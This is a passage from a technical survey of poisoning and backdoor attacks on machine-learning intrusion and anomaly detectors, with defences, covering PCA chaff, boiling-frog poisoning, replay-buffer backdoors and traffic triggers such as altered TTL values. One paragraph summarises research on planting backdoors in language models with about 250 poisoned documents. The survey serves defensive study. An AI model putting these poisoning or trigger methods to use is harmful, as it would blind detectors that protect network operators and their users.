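On average, the centre never moves further than this, however long the attacker continues. An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move it by 0.05 radii, and one who controls half can move it by one radius. Moving it by three radii takes 75% of the traffic. A fixed limit is a much stronger guarantee than an exponential increase in the effort required, because a patient attacker could eventually make that effort.

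For the 20 exploits, this formula predicts that the attacker must send at least 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Kloft and Laskov tested it on an exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%. The attack failed when the attacker sent 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. According to their formula for the speed of the attack, a detector with 1,000 stored points would accept the exploit after about 3,300 new requests, including about 535 from the attacker.

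Most attackers may be unable to generate 15% of the traffic to a busy public website, but 15% of the requests to a little-used internal server could be a few dozen a day.

The limit also depends on the detector continuing to learn from genuine traffic. As the ball moves, some genuine points fall outside it. The detector flags them and stops learning from them, so less of the traffic pulls the centre back. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false-positive rate. If it rises above a chosen limit $\alpha$, the operator stops the learning and restores an earlier version of the detector. The average shift is then at most

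$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\nu$ at 5% and $\alpha$ at 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if the detector never rejected genuine traffic. The check therefore prevents the attack from speeding up, but an attacker with a large enough share of the traffic can still succeed without triggering it.

To apply the check, the operator has to know which alerts are false. Kloft and Laskov measured the false-alarm rate on 500 requests they knew to be harmless. They suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours and checking the rate before the detector learns from that data. Their analysis also assumes that genuine traffic doesn't drift. If it drifted towards the exploit, the attacker would need to send less traffic.

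They assume, in the attacker's favour, that he knows the centre and the radius at every step. They argue that he can estimate both by recording traffic to the same server. An attacker already inside the network could plausibly do this, but an outsider would find it much harder.

### Adding noise to a backbone network

Another family of detectors looks for unusual combinations of traffic volumes across a whole network. The best-studied one monitored Abilene, a research network that connected American universities through 12 hubs. Every five minutes it recorded the volume of traffic on 54 links, so each measurement is a list $y$ of 54 numbers. It was meant to detect denial-of-service floods crossing the network from one hub to another.

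Volumes on different links tend to rise and fall together, for example between day and night. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few patterns that account for most of this variation. Let $Y$ be a week of measurements with the average of each link subtracted. The first pattern is the direction in which the data varies most:

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \|Yw\|$$

The second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For Abilene, four patterns were enough. If $V$ is the matrix with these four as its columns, the part of a measurement that they can't explain is

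$$y_a = (I - VV^\top)\,y$$

The detector raises an alert when $\|y_a\|^2$ exceeds a threshold. A flood between two hubs adds the same volume to every link along its route. No normal pattern does this, so the flood usually leaves a large unexplained part.

The attacker wants his future flood to resemble one of the normal patterns. In the week before the flood, he sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the route the flood will take and varies its volume. PCA selects patterns only by how much the data varies along them, so the chaff shifts them towards that route.

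A simplified case with a single normal pattern shows why timing matters. Suppose the route's direction is at right angles to the pattern, and the chaff rises and falls in step with normal traffic but varies $k$ times as much. The pattern then turns towards the route by an angle whose tangent is $k$, and the squared unexplained part of a flood shrinks to $1/(1+k^2)$ of its former size, which is 80% for $k = 0.5$ and 50% for $k = 1$. If the attacker adds chaff at random times, the pattern doesn't turn until the chaff varies more than the normal traffic.

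Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, used Abilene data to compare random chaff with chaff that grew with the existing traffic on the attacker's incoming link. The的second kind worked better. It doubled the share of floods that the detector missed, from 4% to 8%, while adding only 4% to the average traffic on the poisoned links. They also found that using more than four patterns gave no useful protection.

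A fuller study followed a year later. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, added an attacker who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can send chaff anywhere. No real attacker has this power, but it gives an idea of how bad poisoning could get. Even he did best by sending chaff only along the route he planned to flood. The detector trained on one poisoned week, and the floods came in the next:

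| Attacker's knowledge | Average traffic added | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 3.7% |
| Current traffic on his own incoming link | 10% | 28% |
| All traffic, present and future | 10% | 38% |
| All traffic, present and future | 30% | over 90% |

The 28% is an average over all 144 routes and every five-minute interval of the test week. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that the attacker could try again after a failure. But each failure raises an alert, so an attacker who needs several attempts may well get caught.

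Poisoning also made it impossible to fix the detector by choosing another threshold. With 20% more traffic on the poisoned links, the detector was on average little better than random guessing at any threshold.

The starting figure of 3.7% makes the original detector look better than it usually was, because Rubinstein and colleagues chose the two weeks in which it missed the fewest floods. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had already found, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, that such detectors were difficult to tune on Abilene and a second backbone network, even without an attacker. The experiments are good evidence that chaff can ruin a working PCA detector, but weaker evidence of how well such detectors would have worked in everyday use.

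### Poisoning a little more each week

A sudden increase in traffic might attract attention, so in a boiling-frog attack, the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. The name comes from the folk tale that a frog won't notice water heating up slowly.

The operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything the detector flagged. This filtering misses some chaff because the detector has already learned from earlier chaff. Each week the detector accepts a slightly wider range of traffic, and the attacker then sends chaff that it would have flagged the week before.

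Rubinstein and colleagues tried increasing the chaff at four rates, from 1% to 15% a week. At 5% a week, the detector missed half the floods after three weeks, and at 15% it missed more than 70%. At the three slower rates, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week. At 15%, it rejected more at first, but after a month it rejected no more than at the slower rates.

An attacker who poisons only a single week has to add about 18% to the traffic to make the detector miss half the floods. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes the gradual attack as needing significantly less added traffic. The reduction is smaller than the figure of 5% a week suggests, because traffic that grows by 5% every week is about 16% above its original level by the third. The attacker mostly benefits from the small size of each step, which makes the growth harder to notice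 if the operator compares each week only with the one before. Comparing it with a month or a year earlier would make the increase much easier to see.

These results come from simulated traffic in which every week followed the same pattern. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real Abilene data, but the traffic changed so much that the PCA detector didn't work consistently from one week to the next. They argue that steady traffic is the easiest case for the detector, so a successful attack there is strong evidence of weakness. On a changing network, the attacker could hide among the changes but would also have more trouble predicting what the detector would learn.

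### Antidote, a less sensitive replacement

PCA is easy to distort because it relies on variance, which, like the mean, gives extreme values a lot of weight. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced each sensitive part of the detector with a more robust one and called the result Antidote.

Instead of variance, Antidote measures spread by the median absolute deviation. For a list of values $r_1, \dots, r_n$, this is

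$$1.486 \times \text{median}\,\big|\,r_i - \text{median}(r)\,\big|$$

Multiplying the median absolute deviation by 1.486 makes it agree with the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. The median of those distances is 1, so the scaled result is about 1.5. If an attacker changes the 5 to 5,000, the result is still about 1.5, while the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to more than 2,000.

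Antidote also centres the data on a kind of median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements. It then looks for the direction in which the data have the largest median absolute deviation. No formula gives this direction, so the program tries a grid of angles and repeatedly narrows the search around the best one. It removes the direction it finds from the data and looks for the next.

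Antidote also changes the alert threshold. The original threshold assumes that the unexplained parts of normal measurements follow a bell curve, but the Abilene data had more large values than a bell curve would. Antidote fits a distribution with heavier tails and sets its centre and width from the median and the median absolute deviation, so a few extreme measurements can't raise the threshold much.

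In one demonstration, the all-knowing attacker increased the traffic by 35%, which shifted PCA's main pattern sharply towards the planned flood and Antidote's noticeably less. Rubinstein and colleagues report that Antidote rejected more of the chaff, limited the attacker's success far better than PCA, and protected nearly all the routes. Without poisoning, Antidote made nearly the same trade-off between missed floods and false alarms as PCA.

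Antidote can still be poisoned, because a median can shift when many measurements change. Chaff that affects most of the week's intervals could therefore change the patterns the detector learns. But Antidote makes the attack harder and more conspicuous, which may deter an attacker who must avoid drawing attention to the route he plans to use.

### Industrial control systems

Anomaly detectors for industrial plants monitor readings from pumps, valves and tanks. Operators retrain the detectors as equipment ages and production changes. An attacker who has taken over a sensor can send false readings during retraining so that the detector treats a later attack on the plant as normal.

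Moshe Kravchik and colleagues tested this on autoencoders, the kind of neural network Kitsune uses, in a series of papers from 2020 to 2022. One of their methods starts from normal readings and moves them step by step towards the readings of the planned attack. Another uses gradients to calculate which false readings would help the attack most. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), both methods could poison a detector on artificial signals, but only for a few types and sizes of attack. On data from a water treatment testbed, the autoencoder withstood poisoning for all ten attacks the researchers considered relevant.

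The likely reason is that physical readings depend on one another. If a valve is open and a pump is running, the water level has to rise, and an autoencoder learns such relationships. A false level reading contradicts the valve and pump readings, which the attacker doesn't control. The detector also keeps learning the true relationship from the genuine data. No comparable law stops an attacker from sending more traffic along one route in a backbone network.

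Later work weakens this optimistic result. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2022), Kravchik and colleagues reported successful poisoning on testbed data too, and found the attack harder on a simulated chemical plant because of the plant's own controls. A controller responds to a false reading by adjusting the process, which changes other readings in ways the attacker has to anticipate. Autoencoders in such plants are therefore harder to poison than a centroid or PCA detector on a data network, but they aren't safe. The protection probably comes more from the physics of the plant than from the autoencoder, so these results are weak evidence about autoencoders that monitor ordinary network traffic.

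### Firewall rules learned from live requests

A web firewall can learn what each field of a form normally contains and block everything else. Its rule for a field may specify a type, a range of lengths and a set of permitted characters. An attacker may not need to shift such a rule gradually, as they would the centre of a ball that encloses normal data. If the firewall permits every character it saw in training, a single malicious request is enough to add a dangerous character to the set. This may explain why a handful of poisoned requests spoiled the protection of a username field in *WAPP*.

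That result depends on a score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of malicious requests that the learned rules let through and the share of rules that let through at least one. A set of rules counts as degraded when the score is above 0.1 and as broken when it is above 0.4. If a field has a single rule, the second share is 100% as soon as one attack gets through. The rule then counts as degraded when it lets through more than about 5% of the attacks, and as broken when it lets through more than 25%.

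A free-text field let attacks through even without poisoning. People legitimately type almost anything into a comment box, so any rule loose enough to accept their input probably accepts some attacks too.

WAPP's remedy is to judge how trustworthy requests are before learning from them. It uses seven signals that cover, for example, whether existing firewall rules flagged a request, whether the application answered it normally, and how many different senders submitted similar values and over how long. Commercial firewalls, such as those from Imperva and F5, already require a minimum number of observations before they rely on what they have learned.

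In a test with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned training requests, the seven signals together raised resilience (1 minus the score) from 53% to 90%. An older method of profiling web requests reached 62%. The test used a purpose-built application and simulated attackers, so these figures may not hold for a busy website.

An attacker who knows the signals can also imitate some of them. He can send his requests from many addresses over several weeks, and the existing rules won't flag an attack they don't cover. This takes far more effort than sending a handful of requests, but the extra evidence could also raise the confidence score that WAPP gives a rule learned from them. In the experiments, this score mostly reflected how much evidence supported a rule, not whether the rule was safe. WAPP therefore also tests each rule on a live firewall, with both legitimate and malicious requests, before enforcing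 it.

### Poisoning what a detector remembers

Unlike a detector that never forgets, a neural network trained on new attacks can forget almost everything it learned about old ones. A common remedy is a replay buffer, a small store of old records that the network trains on again at every update. If the buffer contains poisoned records, the network trains on those again too.

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning*, by Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, tests such poisoning on CIC-IDS2017. The detector learned benign traffic and seven kinds of attack in four stages of two classes each. It ended with an accuracy of 0.0052 without a buffer and reached 0.9995 with a clean one.

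The attacker in this study can write to the buffer, which requires much more access than sending traffic. In the first test he gave a wrong label to every record in the buffer, about 6,800 flows by the last stage, and accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053. Ariffin and colleagues describe this as poisoning at a "1% budget", but the 1% is the share of each class's training flows that the buffer held. The result was about the same with buffers of 5% and 10%, because he changed all of those labels too. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if he changed only one label in a hundred.

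The poisoned detector was as inaccurate as one with no buffer. Its accuracy was 0.0053, which is what we would expect from a detector that recognises only the two classes from the final stage, since those made up 0.52% of the test flows. Ariffin and colleagues write that the detector assigned nearly everything to a single class, but its average F1 across the classes was 0.21, which is too high for that. Benign flows made up 77% of the test data, so the detector's false-positive rate must have been above 99%. This is an availability attack that any operator would notice at once.

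The second test was an integrity attack, which was much harder to notice. The attacker planted a backdoor by altering the timing values of some stored flows and labelling those flows benign. The detector learned to treat this timing pattern as a sign of harmless traffic. An attacker can produce this pattern in real traffic by controlling the pauses between packets.

| Size of buffer | Accuracy | Average F1 across classes |
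|---|---|---|
| Clean buffer | 0.9995 | 0.9957 |
| 1%, with backdoor | 0.9992 | 0.9679 |
| 5%, with backdoor | 0.9982 | 0.9047 |
| 10%, with backdoor | 0.9776 | 0.8933 |

Ariffin and colleagues measured the attack success rate for each buffer size at each of the three later stages. Six of the nine results were between 95% and 100%. The other three were 150%, 199% and 220%, which is impossible for a share of flows. They counted how many more attacks the poisoned detector missed than the clean one, then divided by the number of flows to which they had just added the pattern. The count could include ordinary differences between the two detectors, as well as flows that still carried the pattern from an earlier stage.

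The six plausible results are also estimates, since they come from the same method, and each comes from a single training run. Even so, the backdoor almost certainly worked. With the 1% buffer, accuracy fell by only 0.0003, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have missed the backdoor.

The buffer is easier to protect than live traffic, because the operator holds the data and nobody outside needs to change it. Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting the stored records from tampering, checking them for anomalies and periodically rechecking their labels, but they didn't test any of these measures. Tamper protection wouldn't help with records that were poisoned before the detector stored them.

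## Planting hidden triggers in a detector

The attacker who poisoned the replay buffer could write to the operator's stored data, but an attacker can also plant a backdoor through ordinary training data. He picks a pattern, the trigger, that almost never occurs in genuine records, and gets a few records containing it into the training set under the label "benign". Because the trigger perfectly predicts the label in this data, the detector learns to treat it as a sign of harmless activity. The attacker later adds the trigger to his real attacks to make the detector classify them as benign.

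A hidden trigger hardly changes overall accuracy, because clean test records don't contain it and the detector classifies them as before. When Khan and Abusaqer planted a white square in images of digits, accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.2 percentage points, even with 20% of the training images poisoned.

### Wrong labels and clean labels

A simplified detector shows why the labels matter. Suppose that, leaving the trigger aside, it gives a record a score $b$ between 0 (benign) and 1 (hostile), and that it flags scores of 0.5 or more. The attacker adds $k$ records that have the trigger and the label "benign", and no other record has the trigger. If training leaves the rest of the detector alone and only chooses a weight $w$ for the trigger, it minimises $k(b+w)^2 + \lambda w^2$, which gives

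$$w = -\frac{k\,b}{k+\lambda}$$

In a wrong-label attack, the poisoned records are hostile but labelled benign, so $b$ is close to 1 and only the trigger can explain the label. With $\lambda = 5$, six such records give the trigger a weight of −0.55. This lowers the score of a hostile flow with the trigger from 1 to 0.45, and the detector lets it pass.

In a clean-label attack, the records really are benign. If the detector already gives them a score of 0, training has no error to correct and the trigger's weight stays at 0. The attacker therefore needs benign records that look suspicious. At $b = 0.6$ he needs 26 records instead of six, and at 0.5 or below no number is enough. Training a real detector adjusts all its weights together, so it can move the trigger's weight away from 0 even when $b$ is low.

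In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) showed that backdoor attacks can work on malware detectors. They chose their triggers with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature pushes a verdict towards hostile or benign. One kind of trigger combined influential features with values that gave little evidence either way. Another copied a combination of values common in benign files, which made it harder to spot.

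The training set held 600,000 Windows programs, each described by 2,351 features. When 6,000 benign programs (1% of the set) carried an eight-feature trigger, a gradient boosting detector caught less than 3% of the triggered malware that it would otherwise have caught. When 1,500 programs (0.25%) carried the trigger, it caught less than half. Accuracy on files without the trigger fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

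These figures assume an attacker who can set any feature. Severi and colleagues found that their editing program could reliably change only 17 features in arbitrary Windows files. In later tests that limited triggers to those 17, poisoning 1% of the data got only 17% to 44% of triggered malware past the same type of detector. They also ran altered files in an isolated test environment. All the benign files kept their benign label, but only 61% to 66% of the malware still did what its makers intended.

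### Making a trigger out of network traffic

An attacker can place a trigger directly in an image's pixels, but an attacker targeting a network detector has to produce traffic that gives the extracted features the right values without breaking the attack.

Severi and others studied this problem in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*. Each record in their data summarises the connections of one internal machine on one destination port during 30 seconds, mainly as counts, totals, minimums and maximums. The attacker can add connections but can't remove or change genuine ones, so he can raise a total but never lower it. The values also have to be consistent with each other, because protocols use particular ports and packets have a limited size.

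The attacker picks eight influential features and chooses high values for them from malicious traffic. He finds a real malicious record close to those values and takes a run of consecutive connections from it as his trigger. Software under his control then makes the same connections amid traffic that the operator will label benign. A benign record that contains pieces of malicious traffic probably looks suspicious, so it would have a high $b$ in the simplified detector. This may partly explain why the attack works without wrong labels.

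On botnet traffic recorded at a university, poisoning 0.1% of the records got up to 70% of triggered hostile records past a gradient boosting detector, and poisoning 1% got about 95% past it. The attacker didn't need access to the detector, because choosing the trigger's features with a decision tree trained on the attacker's own data worked at least as well on average as querying the detector. The detector's features made a big difference, however. When an autoencoder condensed the traffic into features for a neural network, poisoning 1% of the records got only 7% of triggered records through, and poisoning 10% got 63% through.

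In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019), Bachl, Hartl and colleagues used a much simpler trigger. They changed the time-to-live counter of a flow's first packet by one, so that it differed from the other packets' counters. The difference survives as long as the packets take the same route, and it doesn't interfere with the attack. Only seven of more than two million flows in UNSW-NB15 had a counter that varied. The trigger worked at least 99.8% of the time on both a random forest and a neural network. It works only if the detector has features that reveal this variation, so an operator who doesn't need those features can block the trigger by removing them.

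Timing, which the replay-buffer attack used, is another natural place for a trigger. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning* points out that pacing the packets doesn't change how much data the attacker sends. However, long pauses between packets weaken a flood.

### How few flows are enough

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) poisoned much smaller shares of the training data, from 0.0005% to 1%. They trained a neural network with five hidden layers on 80% of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and planted triggers in one or two features at a time. They conclude that poisoning 0.001% of the training data is enough for an effective backdoor.

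The full dataset has 16,232,943 flows, according to *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020). A training set with 80% of them has about 13 million, so 0.001% is about 130 flows. Spelter and colleagues also removed invalid records, which would make the true numbers slightly lower. The table gives their results for brute-force attacks, in which the attacker tries many passwords:

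| Share poisoned | Approximate number of flows | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 130 | 28% |
| 0.002% | 260 | 79% |
| 0.005% | 650 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1,300 | 100% |
| 0.05% | 6,500 | 100% |

For this attack, 130 flows gave a weak backdoor and 650 gave a perfect one. The claim about 0.001% is based on more favourable combinations of trigger and attack. Triggers in timing features, such as the total time between packets, came close to the maximum success rate at very small budgets when averaged over four kinds of attack. Triggers in packet rates needed many more flows. But when Spelter and colleagues altered two packet rates together, the success rate approached 100% even at the lowest budgets, so leaving timing features out of a detector wouldn't make it safe. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97% in the two-feature tests.

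Some of these triggers would be hard to reproduce in traffic. A flow's packet rate is its number of packets divided by its duration, so an attacker who changes the duration also changes the rate unless he adjusts the number of packets to match. Spelter and colleagues don't state whether the poisoned flows kept their correct labels, so it is hard to judge how much access the attacker would need.

The dataset may also have made the attack easier. *NetSentry* (2022) explains that, because of a recording error, one type of brute-force attack and one type of denial-of-service attack in this dataset contain only packets that open or reset connections. These flows look very similar, so a network can probably learn an unusual value in one feature more easily than it could among varied attacks.

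### When a clean detector falls for the trigger

An attack success rate doesn't by itself show that a backdoor exists. Spelter and colleagues found that clean detectors are often very sensitive to changes in particular features. An attacker can exploit this sensitivity through ordinary evasion, without poisoning anything.

If a poisoned detector misses a share $a$ of the triggered attacks and a clean one misses a share $c$ of the same attacks, poisoning accounts for only $a - c$. With a success rate $a$ of 80%, the backdoor is strong if $c$ is 2% but adds only 5 percentage points if $c$ is 75%.

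Spelter and colleagues looked for the smallest change to each feature that would make a detector call most attacks benign. In a detector with a backdoor in the backward packet rate, four timing features needed the smallest changes, and the backward packet rate ranked 21st. They also compared a detector with a backdoor in the flow's duration to a reference model trained on data they assumed to be clean. The best success rate from changing the duration differed by only 16 points between the two models. The size of the change required differed more.

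Timing triggers may therefore do well partly because clean detectors already react to timing. Spelter and colleagues' comparison of features by budget omits the clean detector's rate, so it can't separate this effect from the backdoor's. The brute-force results are better evidence of a real backdoor. Success rose from 28% to 100% as the number of poisoned flows increased, which a clean detector's sensitivity can't explain.

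Earlier studies partly allowed for this problem. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* counted success only on records that a clean detector classified correctly. This excludes attacks that the detector would have missed anyway, but not necessarily those that the trigger would hide without poisoning. One of its triggers used connections generated by a statistical model to blend in with normal traffic, and got more than 70% of hostile records past a neural network. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, pointed out that this trigger misleads the neural network even without poisoning. They left that case out of their tests of a defence because it was evasion rather than poisoning.

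### Share or number of records

Research on language models suggests that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This held even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

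The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor still depends on the task. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 23 poisoned examples gave a backdoor in a small add-on to a language model a success rate above 90%. In *SilentCall* (2026), which covers language models that operate software tools, no backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the training data. The figure of 250 therefore can't be assumed to hold for network detectors.

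The simplified detector suggests that the number of poisoned records, rather than their share of the data, is the right measure when no genuine record has the trigger. In that case, the formula for $w$ contains the number of poisoned records $k$ but not the size of the training set, so adding clean flows without the trigger has no effect, as with rare attacks. If some genuine attacks happen to have the pattern, they keep their hostile label and offset the poisoned records. A larger dataset contains more of these attacks, so the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data to outnumber them.

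Some training programs minimise the average error rather than the total, while keeping the penalty for complicated rules fixed. This has the same effect as increasing $\lambda$ in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the attacker needs proportionally more records.

None of these studies of intrusion detectors tested whether adding clean data weakens a trigger when the number of poisoned records stays fixed. Until a study does, operators should assume that collecting more clean data won't protect them against a rare trigger. The percentage of poisoned records can also mislead when a dataset is small. In one test in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, on telling chat from video traffic, 0.1% of the training set was a single record.

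### Whether attackers can get the records in

Critics object that these attacks assume unusual access. An attacker who relabels 130 flows in a company's own training set has already broken into a protected system and might do more damage there in other ways.

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, argue that an attacker doesn't need to break into a company to poison its training data if the company gets that data from outside. The attacker could upload a poisoned copy of a dataset to a public site such as Kaggle or Zenodo, imitate the site that hosts the original, or bribe or infiltrate a company that labels data for others. Any of these methods would let the attacker change labels as well as features.

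People do train detectors on such copies. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) used a copy of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from Kaggle and warns that the versions there may have been cleaned to different degrees. Comparing a copy with the original release would normally expose tampering, but a difference doesn't prove much when many legitimate copies also differ from the original.

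This reply is stronger for research than for working detectors, which often do badly when trained on another network's traffic. It also depends on which part of the public data an operator uses. An operator who follows the XeNIDS approach takes only attacks from public datasets and supplies all the benign traffic from their own network, so poisoned flows labelled benign in a public dataset would never enter the training set. The attacker would have to produce them inside the operator's network.

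The objection is weakest for malware, where anyone can upload files to labelling services. As Severi and colleagues explained in 2020, security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs, so they can't easily do without these services. An attacker can upload benign programs containing his trigger, and the antivirus engines will correctly label them benign, but he needs to know which features the detector uses.

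### Searching for the trigger

A clean detector can also be sensitive, so a defender has to compare the suspect detector with a trusted one. Spelter and colleagues create the trusted detector by distillation, which means training a second network to copy the suspect detector's behaviour. They train it only on a small, curated set of data that they assume to be clean, so the copy should learn the normal behaviour but not the backdoor.

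They then examine each feature of both networks in three ways: adding an amount to its value, replacing the value with a fixed one, and replacing it with values from benign flows. For each feature they record the smallest change that makes enough attacks pass as benign, and the highest success rate. Let $D$ be the difference between the two networks in the smallest change, and $A$ the difference in the highest success rate, each divided by its largest value across all features. The feature's score is

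$$\frac{D + A + \sqrt{D^2 + A^2}}{3}$$

In two of the three reported cases, the poisoned feature had the highest score. The backdoor in flow duration scored 1.07, and the next feature scored 0.67. In the third case, the trigger was the total time between backward packets, which scored 0.89, just below the backward packet rate at 0.91. An operator who removed only the top feature in that case would have left the trigger in place.

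The score ranks features but can't show whether a backdoor exists. Because $D$ is divided by its largest value, if the two networks differ at all in $D$, some feature has $D = 1$ and scores at least 0.67, even when the suspect detector is clean. The search also changes one feature at a time, so it may miss a trigger that works only through a combination of features.

A pattern that activates a backdoor may not be the trigger the attacker planted. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes how people without the original trigger or the training data found other patterns that activated a backdoor. Defenders could use such patterns to expose a poisoned classifier, but other attackers could use them to exploit it. A defender who blocks one of these patterns may also leave the original trigger working.

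### Pruning the network

Pruning means disabling some of a network's neurons. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) starts from the idea that a network can learn a backdoor only because it has spare capacity. If some neurons respond to the trigger but stay inactive on clean data, a defender can disable them with little loss of accuracy. Pruning worked on networks that recognise faces, speech and traffic signs, but the paper also describes how an attacker could adapt to it.

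Bachl and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor from network intrusion detectors by pruning the neurons that were least active on a clean validation set a quarter the size of the training set. This failed completely because most neurons were involved in processing both the backdoor and ordinary flows. Training further on clean data barely weakened the backdoor and took longer than training a new network.

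They had more success with random forests. Each tree classifies a record at one of its end points, called leaves, and leaves that no clean record reaches may belong to the backdoor. Removing those leaves eliminated the backdoor on UNSW-NB15 while accuracy stayed at about 99%, even with only 1% of the validation data. On CIC-IDS2017, the trigger still worked about 30% of the time after the removal, probably because more genuine flows in that dataset have a varying time-to-live counter.

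Spelter and colleagues got much better results with a neural network, but they looked for the trigger first. They ranked the neurons by how much their responses differed between flows with and without the trigger, disabled the highest-ranked ones, and trained the network a little further on clean flows it hadn't seen. In the brute-force tests, this cut the backdoor's success rate to 3% or less at four of the five budgets. At 0.005%, where the success rate had just reached 100% before the repair, 26% of attacks still got through. Spelter and colleagues don't explain this exception, so an operator should test the repaired detector rather than assume the backdoor is gone.

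The two studies used different datasets, networks and triggers, so comparing them doesn't prove that knowing the trigger explains their different results. That explanation is plausible, though, because activity on clean data alone didn't identify the neurons behind the backdoor.

### Working without clean data

All these repairs need some clean data, which is expensive in security because experts have to check it. In a 2024 study, Severi and colleagues tested Selective Amnesia, which erases what a network has learned by training it on wrong labels, then retrains it on clean data. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, it didn't stop the backdoor. With 5%, it lowered the attack's success rate from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% didn't stop the attack completely.

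Their own defence needs no clean set. It assumes that the poisoned records have benign labels and resemble one another in the most important features. The defender groups the benign records by those features, trusts the largest group, and trains a detector on it together with the hostile records. He then adds the groups that the detector classifies most easily, retraining after each addition, and discards the last 20% of groups. On botnet traffic, this cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 6.5%. It also discarded useful data, leaving F1 on clean traffic between 86% and 97%. Triggers generated to resemble normal traffic got past the filter more often but were less effective.

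Høyheim and colleagues repair the trained network directly. Their method works on networks whose neurons output zero when their input is negative and pass on the input unchanged otherwise. For any one flow, some neurons are switched off, and the connections through the rest form the active paths from features to verdict. Along these paths the network only multiplies and adds, so its score $h$ (leaving out a constant) is a simple sum:

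$$h = \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\beta_j$ is its weight for this flow, and the product $\beta_j x_j$ measures how much the feature contributed to the verdict. Flows with the same trigger should have similar contributions, so the defender uses the contributions to group the flows that the detector classifies as benign, then compares each smaller group with the largest. If one feature stands out, the defender inspects its values, then sets to zero the connections from that feature to the first-layer neurons that the suspicious group often activates.

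They tested this on simulated attacks on a small company, with triggers in the maximum, or both the maximum and minimum, time-to-live value of a flow. The table shows recall:

| Trigger | Attacks without trigger, before repair | With trigger, before repair | Without trigger, after repair | With trigger, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 91.3% | 5.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Two features | 90.9% | 0% | 90.9% | 90.5% |

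The repair needed no retraining or clean data set, but the defender must have data that contains the trigger. Someone who downloads a finished model without its training data may not have such data. An analyst also has to decide whether the feature that stands out is a backdoor or a genuine sign of harmless traffic, because the method can't distinguish them.

These tests were relatively easy. The one-feature trigger set the maximum to 66, while ordinary flows had values of 62 to 64, so it was obvious on inspection. Høyheim and colleagues also planted it in 1% of the data, and half of those flows were hostile ones relabelled as benign. Only about 3% of flows were hostile, so the attacker had relabelled roughly one in six of them. A backdoor made with 130 flows among 13 million might not form a group large enough for this method to find.

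## Learning when some of the sources are corrupt

An operator can try to repair a backdoored detector by looking for suspicious records, features or neurons. An operator who knows which source supplied each record can also look for suspicious sources. An attacker who controls two of ten sources can put anything into their data but can't change what the other eight send. How much it helps to know the sources depends on how similar the honest ones are.

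### The limit for a single dataset

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that a learner with one partly corrupt dataset isn't guaranteed to find the best rule, however much data it has. In their model, the attacker writes each training record with probability $\eta$, knowing both the true rule and the learner's method.

A simplified version of their proof uses one kind of flow that makes up a share $p$ of the traffic. The learner is choosing between two rules that agree about everything else, but one calls this flow hostile and the other calls it benign. The attacker sends copies of the flow with the wrong label. Genuine copies make up $(1-\eta)p$ of the training set and his make up $\eta$, so the two labels are equally common when

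$$p = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The training set then looks the same whichever rule is true. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error rate of $p$, which is about 11% if the attacker writes 10% of the records. Collecting more data doesn't help, because it adds genuine and false copies at the same rate.

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) gives the attacker more freedom. He sees the clean dataset before choosing which records to replace, so he can remove correct copies as well as add false ones. If the flow makes up $2\eta$ of the traffic, replacing half of its records with false ones leaves the two labels equally common. The limit therefore rises to $2\eta$, or 20% in the same example.

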